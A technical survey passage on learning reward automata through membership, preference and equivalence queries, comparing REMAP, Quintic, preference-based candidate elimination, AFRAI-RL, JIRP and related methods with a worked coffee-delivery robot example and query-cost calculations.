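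Yarullin and Obiedkov describe the same problem in a data set about zoo animals. At most about 0.5% of all attribute combinations belong to the set the learner is trying to describe, so a hypothesis that leaves out nearly all of that set still looks accurate. They conclude that ε has to be 0.005 or less to be meaningful. For a reward automaton, ε has to be smaller than the share of random sequences that earn a reward, and smaller still to rule out errors about the best outcome. Ruling out B with 32 labels takes an ε of about 0.002, which requires 1,845 samples in the first round and about 29,000 over nine rounds. A tester who doesn't know the target can't work out in advance how small ε needs to be.

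The extreme case is a long task that rewards only a single sequence of length n, like a password. Exact learning can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries if wrong hypotheses get only a "no", but Angluin shows that the number of random samples needed for PAC identification grows only linearly with n. If no sample earned a reward, the learner may name any sequence it has not yet seen. This counts as a success under the guarantee because the true password comes up so rarely, but the learner doesn't find the password any faster.

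The theorem holds for any distribution, so the choice of distribution is free. Short sequences with uniformly drawn labels are easy to generate, but they bear little resemblance to a robot's behaviour. In the delivery example, 36% of the samples have only one or two labels, too few to expose A or B. Sequences closer to what a competent robot does would reach the office far more often, and the same ε would then be more informative about the reward at stake.

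### The experiments

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks. Four came from OfficeWorld, the grid of rooms with coffee and mail. These included delivering both items to a certain room and patrolling between rooms indefinitely. The other ten came from CraftWorld, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which an agent collects materials and builds tools in a given order while avoiding hazards.

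They ran the sampled version 100 times on each target with a fixed number of samples per equivalence query, then repeated this with other numbers. For six of the CraftWorld tasks, they plot the course of every run at seven sample sizes between 25 and 500. The sample size did not grow from round to round as the PAC bound requires, so the experiments measure how often a fixed number of samples is enough.

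The first measure was the share of runs that ended with exactly the right automaton. Hsiung and colleagues compared each learned automaton with the target on a test set, which ranged from about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks to 24.6 million for the hardest. Part of the set came from the same random distribution as the samples. The rest followed paths through the target's transitions, so the set also covered sequences that random sampling would almost never produce. A learned automaton counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every sequence in the set. As the number of samples per query rose, the share of correct automata approached 1 on all 14 tasks, while the exact version was correct in every run.

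The second measure was regret, the reward an agent loses because it trained on the learned automaton instead of the target. Hsiung and colleagues trained agents 100 times on the target and ten times on each of the 100 learned automata, then compared the average reward per step near the end of training. Regret went to zero on every task as the number of samples increased. They call the return for agents trained on learned automata the return "under the learned RM", so it is not entirely clear which automaton they used to calculate it. If they used the learned one, an over-valuing error like A's would look like a gain.

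REMAP needed few preference queries. In the exact version, their number closely followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of distinct sequences in the table. L* would use exactly N membership queries. The final table of the earlier L* run holds 120 distinct sequences, which would take about 121 preference queries by this formula. A table with 1,000 sequences would take about 1,460. The sampled version used noticeably more, probably because random counterexamples can be long and REMAP stores every one of their prefixes.

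The teacher in all of these runs was a program with access to the target automaton. It answered preference queries by running both sequences through the target and comparing the outputs. It checked each sampled sequence by running it through both the target and the hypothesis. Its answers were always consistent and unaffected by fatigue, so the results don't measure how well a person would do as the teacher.

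### A person in the program's place

A person would have less work than in the worst case, because the check stops at the first disagreement. Suppose REMAP goes through the same three hypotheses as the L* run, with five labels and ε = d = 0.05. On average, the check rejects the automaton that values everything at 0 after eight or nine samples, and the five-state hypothesis after about ten. The correct automaton must pass all 102 samples of round 3. That makes about 120 sequences, or one hour at thirty seconds each. Removing repeats, as Hsiung and colleagues do, reduces the work a little more, since only about 61 of 74 samples are distinct.

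But each of these answers has to be a value, so the person is in effect answering 120 membership queries, which REMAP was designed to avoid. Comparisons could not replace these values, because REMAP has no way to turn a wrong ranking into a counterexample.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. If the person gives the wrong value 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 102 samples will produce a false counterexample to the correct hypothesis. REMAP treats every answer as a hard constraint, so a false value may contradict comparisons already in the table and leave the solver with no solution. Otherwise, REMAP adds unnecessary states, as L* would. Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a result only for consistent teachers and leave inconsistent ones to future work.

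The experiments' definition of value would also puzzle a person. A sequence's value is the reward for its last step only, and once the task is over the target moves to a final state worth 0. A teacher would have to rank c o above c o n, although the robot has delivered the coffee in both. This convention also makes errors harder to find. A random sequence exposes B only if it ends at the moment of the double delivery, which happens in one in five of the sequences that get that far. The convention therefore lowers B's error rate from 4.9% to about 1% with five labels, and from 0.22% to about 0.04% with 32.

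### Feedback on a whole sequence

Quintic, a later algorithm from the same group, removes this oddity. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) lets the value of a sequence be the sum of the outputs along the way, a discounted sum in which later outputs count for less, a product, or, as before, the last output alone.

When outputs are summed, strong feedback gives the learner less information about any single state. If the teacher returns c m o with the value 2, the learner can infer only that the outputs of the states on this path add up to 2. Several sets of outputs may satisfy all such equations. Before it changes the structure, Quintic therefore makes a separate equivalence query for every automaton that fits the current states and transitions. It also discards any structure that contradicts earlier feedback, without asking the teacher.

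Quintic also works with weak feedback, where the teacher says only that the predicted total for a sequence is wrong. Hsiung and colleagues compared weak and strong feedback on 25 targets, with 100 runs for each variant of the algorithm. Strong feedback did not reliably reduce the number of the learner's conjectures, although it tended to save computing time. This is encouraging for human teachers, who may find it easier to say that a total is wrong than to give the right one.

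The equivalence check in these experiments is always exact, though. A program compares the transitions and outputs of two written automata and finds the counterexample. A person giving weak feedback would not have to give the number but would still have to find the counterexample.

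## Membership and preference queries over a fixed set of candidates

A learner does not need equivalence queries if it starts from a finite list of automata and assumes that one of them is the target. Each answer from the teacher rules out part of the list, and when one candidate is left, the learner returns it without asking whether it is right. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that works this way. REMAP has no such list, because it adds states whenever the answers require them.

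The candidates in this method are simpler than reward automata. They accept a sequence as good or reject it as bad, and a membership query asks the teacher for that verdict. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot isn't sure whether an office visit without coffee counts, or whether the plant matters. There are then four candidates:

| Candidate | States | o | p c o | c o | c m o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
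| Coffee needed, plant matters (B) | 4 | bad | bad | good | good |
| Coffee needed, plant ignored | 3 | bad | good | good | good |
| Any visit counts, plant matters | 3 | good | bad | good | good |
| Any visit counts, plant ignored | 2 | good | good | good | good |

The first is hypothesis B, if we read its value of 1 as "good".

### How answers remove candidates

A verdict removes every candidate that disagrees with it. If the teacher calls o bad, the last two rows go.

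A preference query has four possible answers: the first sequence is better, the second is better, they are equal, or the teacher can't compare them. To draw conclusions from these answers, Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's preferences respect membership, so the teacher never ranks a bad sequence above a good one or level with it. Let φ(x) be 1 if a candidate accepts the sequence x and 0 if it rejects it. The candidate survives only if

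φ(x) ≤ φ(y) whenever the teacher ranks y at least as high as x.

Suppose the learner asks the teacher to compare o with p c o. If the teacher prefers o, because at least the plant is intact, the learner eliminates only the second candidate, since it accepts p c o and rejects o. If the teacher calls them equal, the learner eliminates the second and third candidates, and a single membership query on o then decides between the other two. If the teacher answers "can't compare", the learner eliminates no candidates.

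Preference queries cannot remove a candidate that accepts every sequence or one that accepts none, because both are compatible with any ranking. Removing either one requires a membership query.

For reward automata, a more serious limitation is that preferences between two good sequences have no effect. If a teacher says that c m o is better than c o, all four candidates survive, because they all accept both sequences. B then correctly identifies the good deliveries but is still a wrong reward automaton, because it gives both sequences the same reward. Shah and colleagues leave combining automata with reward thresholds to future work.

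### Choosing the next question

The designer sets a price a for each membership query and b for each preference query, and the learner tries to keep the total cost low:

cost = a × (membership queries) + b × (preference queries)

Planning a whole series of questions would take too much computation, so the learner looks one question ahead.

1. It picks two surviving candidates and up to four sequences that tell them apart. For automata, a constraint solver finds candidates of a given size that fit all the answers so far, so the program never has to write out the list.
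2. From these sequences it forms the membership query and the preference query that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
3. It gives each query a loss, which is the query's price divided by the higher of the two prices, times the share of candidates expected to remain.
4. Two rules recommend how likely the learner should be to ask each query. One goes by the worst-case loss and ignores the answer "can't compare", while the other goes by the average loss of that type of query so far. An algorithm called exp4 gives more weight to whichever rule has worked better, and the learner then draws a query at random.

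This loss can favor queries that teach the learner nothing. If a membership query is weighted eight times as heavily as a preference query, a membership query that halves the list has a loss of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a preference query that removes nothing has a loss of only 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. The learner may therefore keep making uninformative preference queries, which probably explains some of the high counts in the experiments.

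### What the experiments measured

The set of all automata is infinite, so the learner can't start with a complete list. It looks for the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, then asks an equivalence query about it. In the experiments, a program answered every query, including the equivalence queries. Shah and colleagues report query counts but not accuracy, presumably because a program that knows the target accepts nothing else. The results show how far preference queries can replace membership queries, but the experiments didn't test stopping without a teacher's "yes".

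In the main experiment, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It starts with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and it has to learn that after getting wet it must visit a dryer before recharging. The program ranked sequences at random, subject to the membership rule, and labelled about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. A version of L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. The new learner also needed 2 equivalence queries, but it needed fewer than 11 membership queries when each counted as much as four preference queries. As that ratio doubled from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, each membership query avoided required about two more preference queries.

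In the second experiment, which used no automata, a car had to learn how long a trip its passenger would accept and how much distance to keep from other cars. Over 100 random targets, it took about 2.4 preference queries to save one membership query. Introducing preference queries sometimes increased the number of membership queries at first.

Shah and colleagues also tested the Tomita languages, seven small automata that read sequences of zeros and ones and are often used as a benchmark. The fourth, for example, rejects any sequence with too many zeros in a row. The table gives averages over 20 runs with a cost ratio of 8 to 1. The costs follow from the formula above and leave out equivalence queries, whose number was the same with and without preferences.

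| Language | Membership queries, no preferences | Membership queries, with preferences | Preference queries | Cost, no preferences | Cost, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
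| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Adding preference queries cut the weighted query total by more than half for language 5 but raised it for languages 4 and 7, which needed the most membership queries without them. In larger versions of language 4, each membership query saved required more preference queries. With six states, weighting a membership query eight times as heavily as a preference query, instead of equally, saved about 9 membership queries and added 184 preference queries.

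Another test used automata that have 5 to 40 states and check whether a sequence's length is a multiple of some number. On average, the learner asked more equivalence queries than membership queries at every size and ratio. With 40 states and a ratio of 8 to 1, it averaged 11.3 membership queries, 31.4 preference queries and 22.6 equivalence queries. A person could answer the membership and preference queries, but much of the information came from the equivalence queries.

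It is unclear whether people would find the mixture easier. Shah and colleagues expect people to answer preference queries more accurately than membership queries, but two of the three studies they cite for this are about alternatives to rating scales in developmental research and medical imaging, and judging event sequences may be different.

### When the surviving candidates agree

If the list of candidates never changes, the learner can stop without a "yes" from the teacher once only one candidate is left or all the remaining candidates agree on every sequence. In the delivery example, only B remains after the teacher calls two sequences, o and p c o, bad.

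The same procedure works for reward automata if the teacher gives values instead of verdicts. Suppose the four candidates assign 1 to good sequences and 0 to bad ones. The teacher correctly assigns 0 to both o and p c o, and the learner again returns B. But the target has seven states and no candidate has more than four, so the target is not among the candidates.

The learner didn't ask about c m o because all four candidates value it at 1, which is too low. It picks sequences on which the surviving candidates disagree, so it can't detect an error they all share. If the designer had thought of the mail and forgotten the plant, every candidate would have overvalued p c o, as hypothesis A does, and the learner wouldn't have asked about that either.

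Six answers would have exposed the problem. If the empty sequence, c, c m and o are worth 0, c o is worth 1 and c m o is worth 2, then the empty sequence, c, c m, c o and c m o must all lead to different states. No automaton with four or fewer states can fit these answers, so they would rule out every candidate even if the list contained all automata up to that size. If no candidates remain, the designer knows that the target was missing from the list or that an answer was wrong, but a learner that stops when one candidate is left may never rule that one out.

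If the teacher gives only verdicts, this kind of questioning can't reveal that the target is missing from the candidates. Some remaining candidates accept the chosen sequence and others reject it, so at least one candidate survives every answer, whatever the teacher wants. Preference queries can reveal a missing target. For example, if one of two remaining candidates accepts only the first sequence and the other accepts only the second, the answer "equal" removes both.

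### The guarantee and the price of a longer list

Shah and colleagues prove that if the target is on the list, their learner identifies it with probability 1 after a finite number of queries. The probability is over the learner's random choice of queries. Because the losses are bounded, the chance of a membership query that separates two remaining candidates never falls below some fixed positive level. Each such query removes at least one candidate, and the list is finite. The theorem gives no bound on the number of queries and no guarantee if the target is missing from the list.

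Including every automaton up to a certain size, such as seven states, can make it almost certain that the list contains the target, but this requires the same guess about the number of states as the W-method.

The number of candidates grows very fast with the number of states. *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, gives bounds that imply that, with five labels, there are more than 60 trillion times as many accept-or-reject candidates with up to seven states as with up to four. If every question halved the list of candidates, the number of answers needed would rise only from about 40 to about 90. Both lists are longer for reward automata with three possible values.

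A manageable set of questions exists for the delivery target. With k = 0, the W-method's list for this target has 94 distinct sequences, and no other automaton with up to seven states gives the same values on all of them. At thirty seconds each, a person could answer them in 47 minutes. But the learner can't generate this list, because that requires the target automaton, which it doesn't have.

Other targets on the same list are much harder to find. An automaton that accepts a single sequence of five labels has seven states, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 such sequences if there are five labels to choose from. By Angluin's password argument, the learner may need 3,124 membership queries, which would take 26 hours to answer. With 32 labels, it may need about 33.5 million. Preference queries hardly help, since each removes at most two of these candidates. A longer list makes the assumption safer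 for every target, but the learner must also rule out odd candidates that a designer would have left off.

With a shorter list, the problem is that the learner can finish before it has asked enough queries to notice a wrong answer. Shah and colleagues detect mistakes by looking for contradictions, such as circular preferences, and drop the answers responsible. In a test on Tomita language 6, the learner asked more queries as the program's error rate rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%. But if the teacher in the delivery example calls p c o good by mistake, the two verdicts leave only the candidate that needs coffee and ignores the plant, and no contradiction reveals the mistake.

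Shah and colleagues suggest adding redundant queries from a test distribution at the end, which gives a PAC guarantee. A single final check with ε = d = 0.05 requires the teacher to judge 60 random sequences. The check has the same weakness as REMAP's. With 32 labels and REMAP's distribution, it would detect B's missing mail only about 12% of the time, even if the teacher gave values.

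## AFRAI-RL: letting an agent trained on the hypothesis look for errors

Random label sequences make poor tests because few of them look like deliveries. A robot that is learning to earn rewards reaches the office far more often, so its attempts may expose errors that random sampling misses. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) use such an agent as the teacher for L* in their algorithm AFRAI-RL, described in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The agent acts in an environment that gives the true reward at every step, and if the hypothesis predicts a different reward, the learner has a counterexample.

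### Comparing predicted and actual rewards

AFRAI-RL uses Mealy automata, which have a reward on each transition. If episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many possible rewards, some automaton can represent the reward exactly, because in the worst case it can have a separate state for every history.

An agent that acts at random supplies the first counterexample. From then on the algorithm repeats a loop:

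1. L* fills its table through membership queries and builds a hypothesis.
2. The agent runs an episode in the product of environment and hypothesis. It usually takes the action it currently rates highest and sometimes a random one.
3. After each step it updates its ratings by Q-learning, a standard training method.
4. The program compares the rewards the environment paid with those the hypothesis predicts for the same labels. If they match at every step, the agent runs another episode.
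5. If they differ anywhere, the episode's labels and rewards go back to L* as a counterexample.

The rating q(x, w, a) estimates the future reward for taking action a when the environment is in state x and the hypothesis in state w. If the action earns the reward r and leads to x′ and w′, the update is

q(x, w, a) ← (1 − α) q(x, w, a) + α (r + γ max q(x′, w′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The number α sets how far one observation moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

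Suppose the plant stands on the shortest route from the coffee machine to the office, and the agent uses hypothesis A, which ignores the plant. The agent picks up coffee, knocks over the plant and walks into the office. Without the uneventful steps, the labels are c p o. A predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1, but the environment gives 0, 0 and 0. L* then receives the episode with its actual rewards, which is the strong feedback that REMAP needs from its teacher, and no person has to look for the error. Hypothesis B's error would probably take longer to find, because an agent that takes coffee straight to the office discovers the extra reward for mail only by exploring.

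The reward r in the update comes from the environment, so the agent can make some progress even with a wrong hypothesis. The hypothesis supplies the agent's memory, w, and rewards for situations the agent is not in. After each step, the program works out the reward the hypothesis would have given from each of its other states and updates those ratings too. For example, when the robot enters the office empty-handed, it also updates its rating for entering with coffee. The agent therefore needs less experience, but any mistakes in the hypothesis spread to these extra ratings.

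### Acting out a membership query

L* also needs answers to membership queries, and the agent can only find out what a sequence earns by producing it. AFRAI-RL turns each query into a yes-or-no question about a sequence of labels and its rewards, such as whether c m o earns 0, 0 and 2. It first searches the stored episodes. The answer is "yes" if an episode begins with exactly these labels and rewards, and "no" if the same labels earned different rewards. If no stored episode answers the question, the agent tries to produce the sequence.

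The agent needs a different goal for this, so AFRAI-RL keeps a second set of ratings. It trains them on a small automaton built for the query, which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent obtains the next label in the sequence. For c m o, the agent gets 1 for getting the coffee, then 1 for picking up the mail and 1 for reaching the office, in that order.

After C failed episodes, the learner records a provisional "no" and moves on. Xu, Wu and colleagues set C to 500. If a later episode begins with the queried labels and rewards, the learner changes the answer to "yes" and checks its table again.

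Some of these provisional answers can never change, because the map makes the queried sequence impossible. For example, c m o cannot occur if the mail room is several steps from the coffee machine. The query automaton ignores labels between the queried ones, so c n n m n o still earns the full reward, but it doesn't answer the query about c m o. The learner then records a "no" for every combination of rewards that c m o might have earned. To fit such answers, its automaton has to represent which sequences the map allows as well as the rewards they earn, and it may grow much larger than the target.

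### An equivalence query without a "yes"

AFRAI-RL's equivalence routine runs episodes until it finds a mismatch, so it can never return the "yes" that ends a run of L*. If the hypothesis is right, the routine continues until the training budget runs out. These episodes are not wasted, because they also train the agent.

A long run without a mismatch is only statistical evidence that the hypothesis is correct, like a pass in REMAP's sampled check. But REMAP draws its sequences from a fixed distribution, while AFRAI-RL gets them from an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. A low error rate in the agent's episodes implies little about sequences it rarely produces.

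### The convergence theorem

Xu, Wu and colleagues prove that, as the number of episodes goes to infinity, AFRAI-RL converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. The automaton it learns agrees with the target on every label sequence the environment can produce. Each episode has to last at least

2^(|M|+1) (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| the number in the target.

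They take this length from an earlier algorithm, JIRP, which Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, developed. It is a limit on how long the shortest sequence that exposes an error can be:

1. Convert the target into a machine that reads labels paired with rewards and accepts them if the rewards are right. This takes one extra state for wrong rewards, so the machine has |A| + 1 states.
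2. Different places on the map can produce the same labels. A machine that tracks which label sequences are possible has to remember the set of places where the robot might be, and there are up to 2^|M| such sets.
3. Combining the two gives up to 2^|M| (|A| + 1) states. The hypothesis, if it is no larger than the target, gives at most as many.
4. If two such machines differ at all, they differ on some sequence no longer than the sum of their sizes minus one.

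For an office with 108 cells and a target with five states, this comes to about 4 × 10³³ steps, whereas episodes in the office experiments lasted 200 to 800 steps.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, but its bound is also far larger than necessary. The shortest path to a mismatch never repeats a combination of robot position, hypothesis state and target state, so it has at most |M| × |A|² steps if the hypothesis is no larger than the target. In the example, that is 108 × 5 × 5 = 2,700 steps, and many of those combinations cannot occur.

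Long episodes make it possible to find an error, but the theorem sets no limit on how many episodes this takes. The proof relies on the agent's random actions. With four actions and a 10% chance of acting at random, each action has a guaranteed probability of only 2.5% per step, so the guaranteed chance of completing a specific ten-step detour is about one in 10¹⁶ per attempt. Agents usually do better, especially early in training, when their ratings don't yet favour one route.

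### The experiments

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL in a 9 × 12-cell office and a 21 × 21-cell simplified Minecraft. In both, the robot had a 5% chance of slipping to each side. They compared it with JIRP-SAT, a version of JIRP that uses a logic solver; LRM-QRM, which treats learning a reward machine as an optimisation problem; and PPO2, a general deep-learning method that received a history of past states as its memory. Each task had ten runs. The table gives the average number of training steps before a method reached an optimal policy.

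| Task | Episode length | Training budget | AFRAI-RL | Baselines that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: visit a, b, a, c | 200 | 1 million | 0.2 million | None |
| Office: visit b, c, a repeatedly | 800 | 2 million | 1.8 million | None |
| Office: visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 6 million | 4.0 million | JIRP-SAT, 4.5 million |
| Minecraft: make a hammer | 400 | 400,000 | 190,000 | None |
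| Minecraft: make a spear | 400 | 250,000 | 170,000 | None |

AFRAI-RL was the only method to converge in four of the five tasks. In the remaining one it needed about 11% fewer steps than JIRP-SAT. (The paper's introduction describes AFRAI-RL as at worst "88.8% faster" than any baseline, but that figure seems to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 million.)

The step counts are surprisingly low for a method that may spend 500 episodes on one query. In the hammer task, 190,000 steps amount to 475 full-length episodes. Unless the count excludes episodes spent on membership queries, not even one query can have timed out before the agent converged in an average run. Stored episodes must then have answered many of these queries, which is plausible for tasks that reward a single fixed order of visits.

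These results are good evidence that AFRAI-RL trains agents quickly, but they don't show how often the final automaton was correct. They measure the agent's reward, and an agent can earn the maximum reward with an automaton that is wrong about behaviour the agent has no reason to try.

### When the agent cannot produce the queried sequence

Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, had combined L* with reinforcement learning in much the same way. Their equivalence check searches the stored episodes for a counterexample and, if there is none, continues training until one appears or time runs out. For a membership query, the agent attempts the queried actions without any extra reward for partial progress, and the answer is "no" after a set number of failures. They also prove that the method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent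 keeps trying every action with some minimum probability.

The experiments show that the method depends heavily on whether the agent can carry out the queries. It worked well on slot machines, where the agent could produce any sequence of pulls. In one task, the agent earned a reward for pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. In a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick, moves went as intended only 60% of the time, so a query that specified ten successful moves would succeed in about 0.6% of attempts.

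When the robot earned a reward for picking fruit only after cleaning all the stains, one version of the L* learner made no significant progress in 25 million steps. Gaon and Brafman attribute this to the sparse traces the agent could observe, which led to a large automaton fitted to one map. The L* learners reached the optimal policy when the reward depended only on the robot's two previous actions.

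JIRP avoids this difficulty because it makes no membership queries. It keeps the episodes in which predicted and actual rewards differed, and a solver looks for the smallest automaton that fits them all, trying one state, then two, and so on. The hypotheses never repeat, never shrink and never have more states than the target, so their number is finite. The drawback is that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard. Xu, Gavran and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with a faster method that merges states, although it loses the guarantee.

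In one of these experiments, a car had to stop at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads. JIRP learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. In one typical run, the final automaton differed from the true one, but the two agreed on every sequence the car could produce. The convergence theorems for JIRP and AFRAI-RL guarantee only this agreement, and the two automata might disagree on a different map.

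### When one mismatch may be chance

These methods assume that the same sequence of events always earns the same reward. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and the office rejects it. If AFRAI-RL's hypothesis predicts a reward for every delivery, the first weak cup looks like an error in the automaton.

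Their automata give probabilities for the possible rewards and next states. An episode is a counterexample only if it would be impossible under the hypothesis, or if it leads to a part of the automaton where the learner has too little data. The search ends after a chosen number of episodes without a counterexample, and this method does treat that as a "yes" to the equivalence query.

To decide whether two histories lead to different states, the learner compares how often each reward followed them. It treats the histories as different if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than

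√(½ ln(2/C)) × (√(1/N) + √(1/N′)).

N and N′ are the numbers of observations, and C is a confidence level. Dohmen and colleagues suggest C = 1/M³ after M samples. By this rule, distinguishing a coffee machine that fails 10% of the time from one that never fails requires about 5,750 deliveries from each, even if the learner takes no other samples.

A hypothesis can also pass the check with the wrong probabilities. If its failure rate is 10% and the true rate is 30%, both good and weak coffee are possible under the hypothesis, so no episode is a counterexample. The learner adds the new episodes to its counts, and a later hypothesis would correct the rate, but the check doesn't trigger one.

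*Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) says that the automata learners Gaon and Brafman used are sensitive to noisy data and tend to produce large automata even for simple rewards. It replaces them with a learner that tolerates noise and limits the automaton's size. Noise is still a problem, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses it both in learning reward machines and in using them.

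### Learning without labels

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function but keeps JIRP's loop. After an episode with a mismatch, its algorithm, LSRM, finds the smallest automaton that fits all the counterexamples and restarts training. The automaton's transitions depend on conditions on the raw state of the environment, such as 2 ≤ x < 3 for the robot's position. The user can supply the possible conditions or only a template for them. With a template, the solver also finds the numbers.

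This could help with events that nobody thought to label. If the labelling function outputs n for a broken plant, the same labels sometimes earn a reward and sometimes don't, and no deterministic automaton over those labels can fit both outcomes. LSRM could learn that deliveries earn nothing after the robot has crossed a certain cell. In the experiments, the symbolic methods matched existing reward-machine methods without labels.

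The convergence proof for the version in which the conditions are given requires the agent to observe every state sequence infinitely often. That is impossible in a continuous space, where Krug and Neider also ran experiments. The versions that use neural networks are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

Shehab and colleagues use neither labels nor rewards. They infer the automaton from trajectories of raw states and information about the policy that produced them, and in an active version they also request extensions of those trajectories. Their method does not require an environment that provides the true reward, but it assumes an agent whose policy already reflects the task.

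### A person in the environment's place

All of these learners except the last depend on an environment that already contains the right reward function. Each reward both trains the agent and tests the hypothesis, and the automaton mainly gives the agent a useful memory. When a person wants to teach a robot a new task, this reward function usually doesn't exist, and the automaton is supposed to provide it.

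In the first office task, AFRAI-RL needed about 200,000 steps, each with its own reward. A person scoring whole episodes instead would have to score about 1,000, which would take more than eight hours at thirty seconds each. At that rate, the longest office task would take about 42 hours. Thirty seconds is optimistic for an episode of several hundred steps, and a single score would not identify the step where the prediction went wrong.

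The agent's training would also change, because the hypothesis would provide the only rewards between the person's scores. An agent trained on A would keep earning a reward of 1 for coffee it had carried past a broken plant. Its rollouts would repeatedly contain the counterexample, but the learner would receive it only if the person watched one of those episodes and objected.

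## An expert's expected score as a check on the agent's own policy

A person who knows a robot's job may be able to estimate roughly how well a good robot should do, even though nobody can score every step of its training. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses one such estimate to help L* learn a reward automaton. As in AFRAI-RL, the environment pays the true rewards and the learner compares them with its predictions. But here the agent follows the best policy for its hypothesis without random exploration, and a human expert supplies one average reward that the agent should be able to reach.

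### How the number is used

The agent knows the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, but not the rewards. It can return to its starting point at any time through a reset action, which also puts the target and the hypothesis back in their initial states. The method then repeats a loop:

1. L* fills its table through membership queries and builds a hypothesis.
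2. A program called Storm computes the best policy for this hypothesis and the average reward per step that the hypothesis predicts for it.
3. If the prediction is below the expert's number, the hypothesis must be wrong, provided the number is attainable. The agent then picks actions uniformly at random, resets included, until it finds a counterexample.
4. Otherwise the agent follows the best policy for as long as the actual rewards match the predicted ones.
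5. Any counterexample sends the learner back to step 1.

Known dynamics also make membership queries easier to answer. Storm can find the strategy that is most likely to produce the queried sequence on each try, or the one that needs the fewest steps on average, counting resets. If each try has a 30% chance of producing the sequence, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten tries will. Uneventful steps aren't part of the sequence, so the robot can act out c m o even if the rooms are far apart.

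### What the agent finds by following its own policy

Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers step 4. With probability 1, an agent that follows the best policy for its hypothesis either earns the average reward the hypothesis predicts or finds a counterexample.

The proof tracks the states of the environment, the target and the hypothesis together. Under a fixed policy, the next combination depends only on the current one. Rens and colleagues add a state that the process enters when the two automata's rewards differ and then never leaves. Any finite process of this kind ends up, with probability 1, in a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. If that set is the mismatch state, the agent has found a counterexample. Otherwise, no mismatch is possible in the set, so from then on the agent earns what the hypothesis predicts. The reset lets the agent get from any situation to any other,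 so the best predicted average is the same wherever the agent ends up.

The theorem says nothing about whether the predicted reward is a good one. Let V_R(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under the target R, and V_H(π) the average that the hypothesis H predicts for it. Let π_R and π_H be the best policies for R and H. If the agent never finds a counterexample, V_R(π_H) = V_H(π_H). This is at least V_H(π_R), because no policy scores higher than π_H under H. The agent's loss is therefore limited:

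V_R(π_R) − V_R(π_H) ≤ V_R(π_R) − V_H(π_R)

The right-hand side is the amount by which the hypothesis under-values the truly best policy. If the hypothesis only over-values, this amount is zero or negative, and the agent loses nothing in the long run, because either it acts on the error and finds a counterexample or the error doesn't affect its reward. An under-valuing error can reduce the agent's reward forever.

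The delivery example shows both cases, if we score each delivery separately for now. Hypothesis A omits the plant. If the plant is on the shortest route to the office, A's agent fetches coffee and mail, walks through the plant and gets 0 instead of the predicted 2, so its first rollout exposes the error. If the plant is elsewhere, the agent may never touch the plant. A is still wrong, but its agent earns 2, the highest possible score.

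Hypothesis B leaves out the mail, so its agent takes the coffee straight to the office and earns 1, as B predicts. It can do this a thousand times without a mismatch. The agent reveals the error only by luck, for instance if the mail room is on the way.

| Hypothesis | Predicted | Earned | Do rollouts expose it? | Does the number 2 expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plant on the route | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
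| A, plant elsewhere | 2 | 2 | No, but nothing is lost | No |
| B, mail room off the route | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Target | 2 | 2 | Nothing to expose | No |

L* would never propose B, but it does propose hypotheses with the same kind of fault. In the earlier L* run, the five-state hypothesis counted the mail only if the robot picked it up after the coffee. Suppose a corridor runs from the start past the mail room (5 steps away) and the coffee machine (10 steps) to the office (15 steps). The robot picks up the mail as it passes, fetches the coffee, and then walks back to the mail room for mail it is already carrying. It earns 2 when it reaches the office, as predicted, and no rollout contradicts the hypothesis. But each round takes 25 moves and a reset instead of 15 and a reset, so the robot's average reward per step is 0.077 instead of 0.125.

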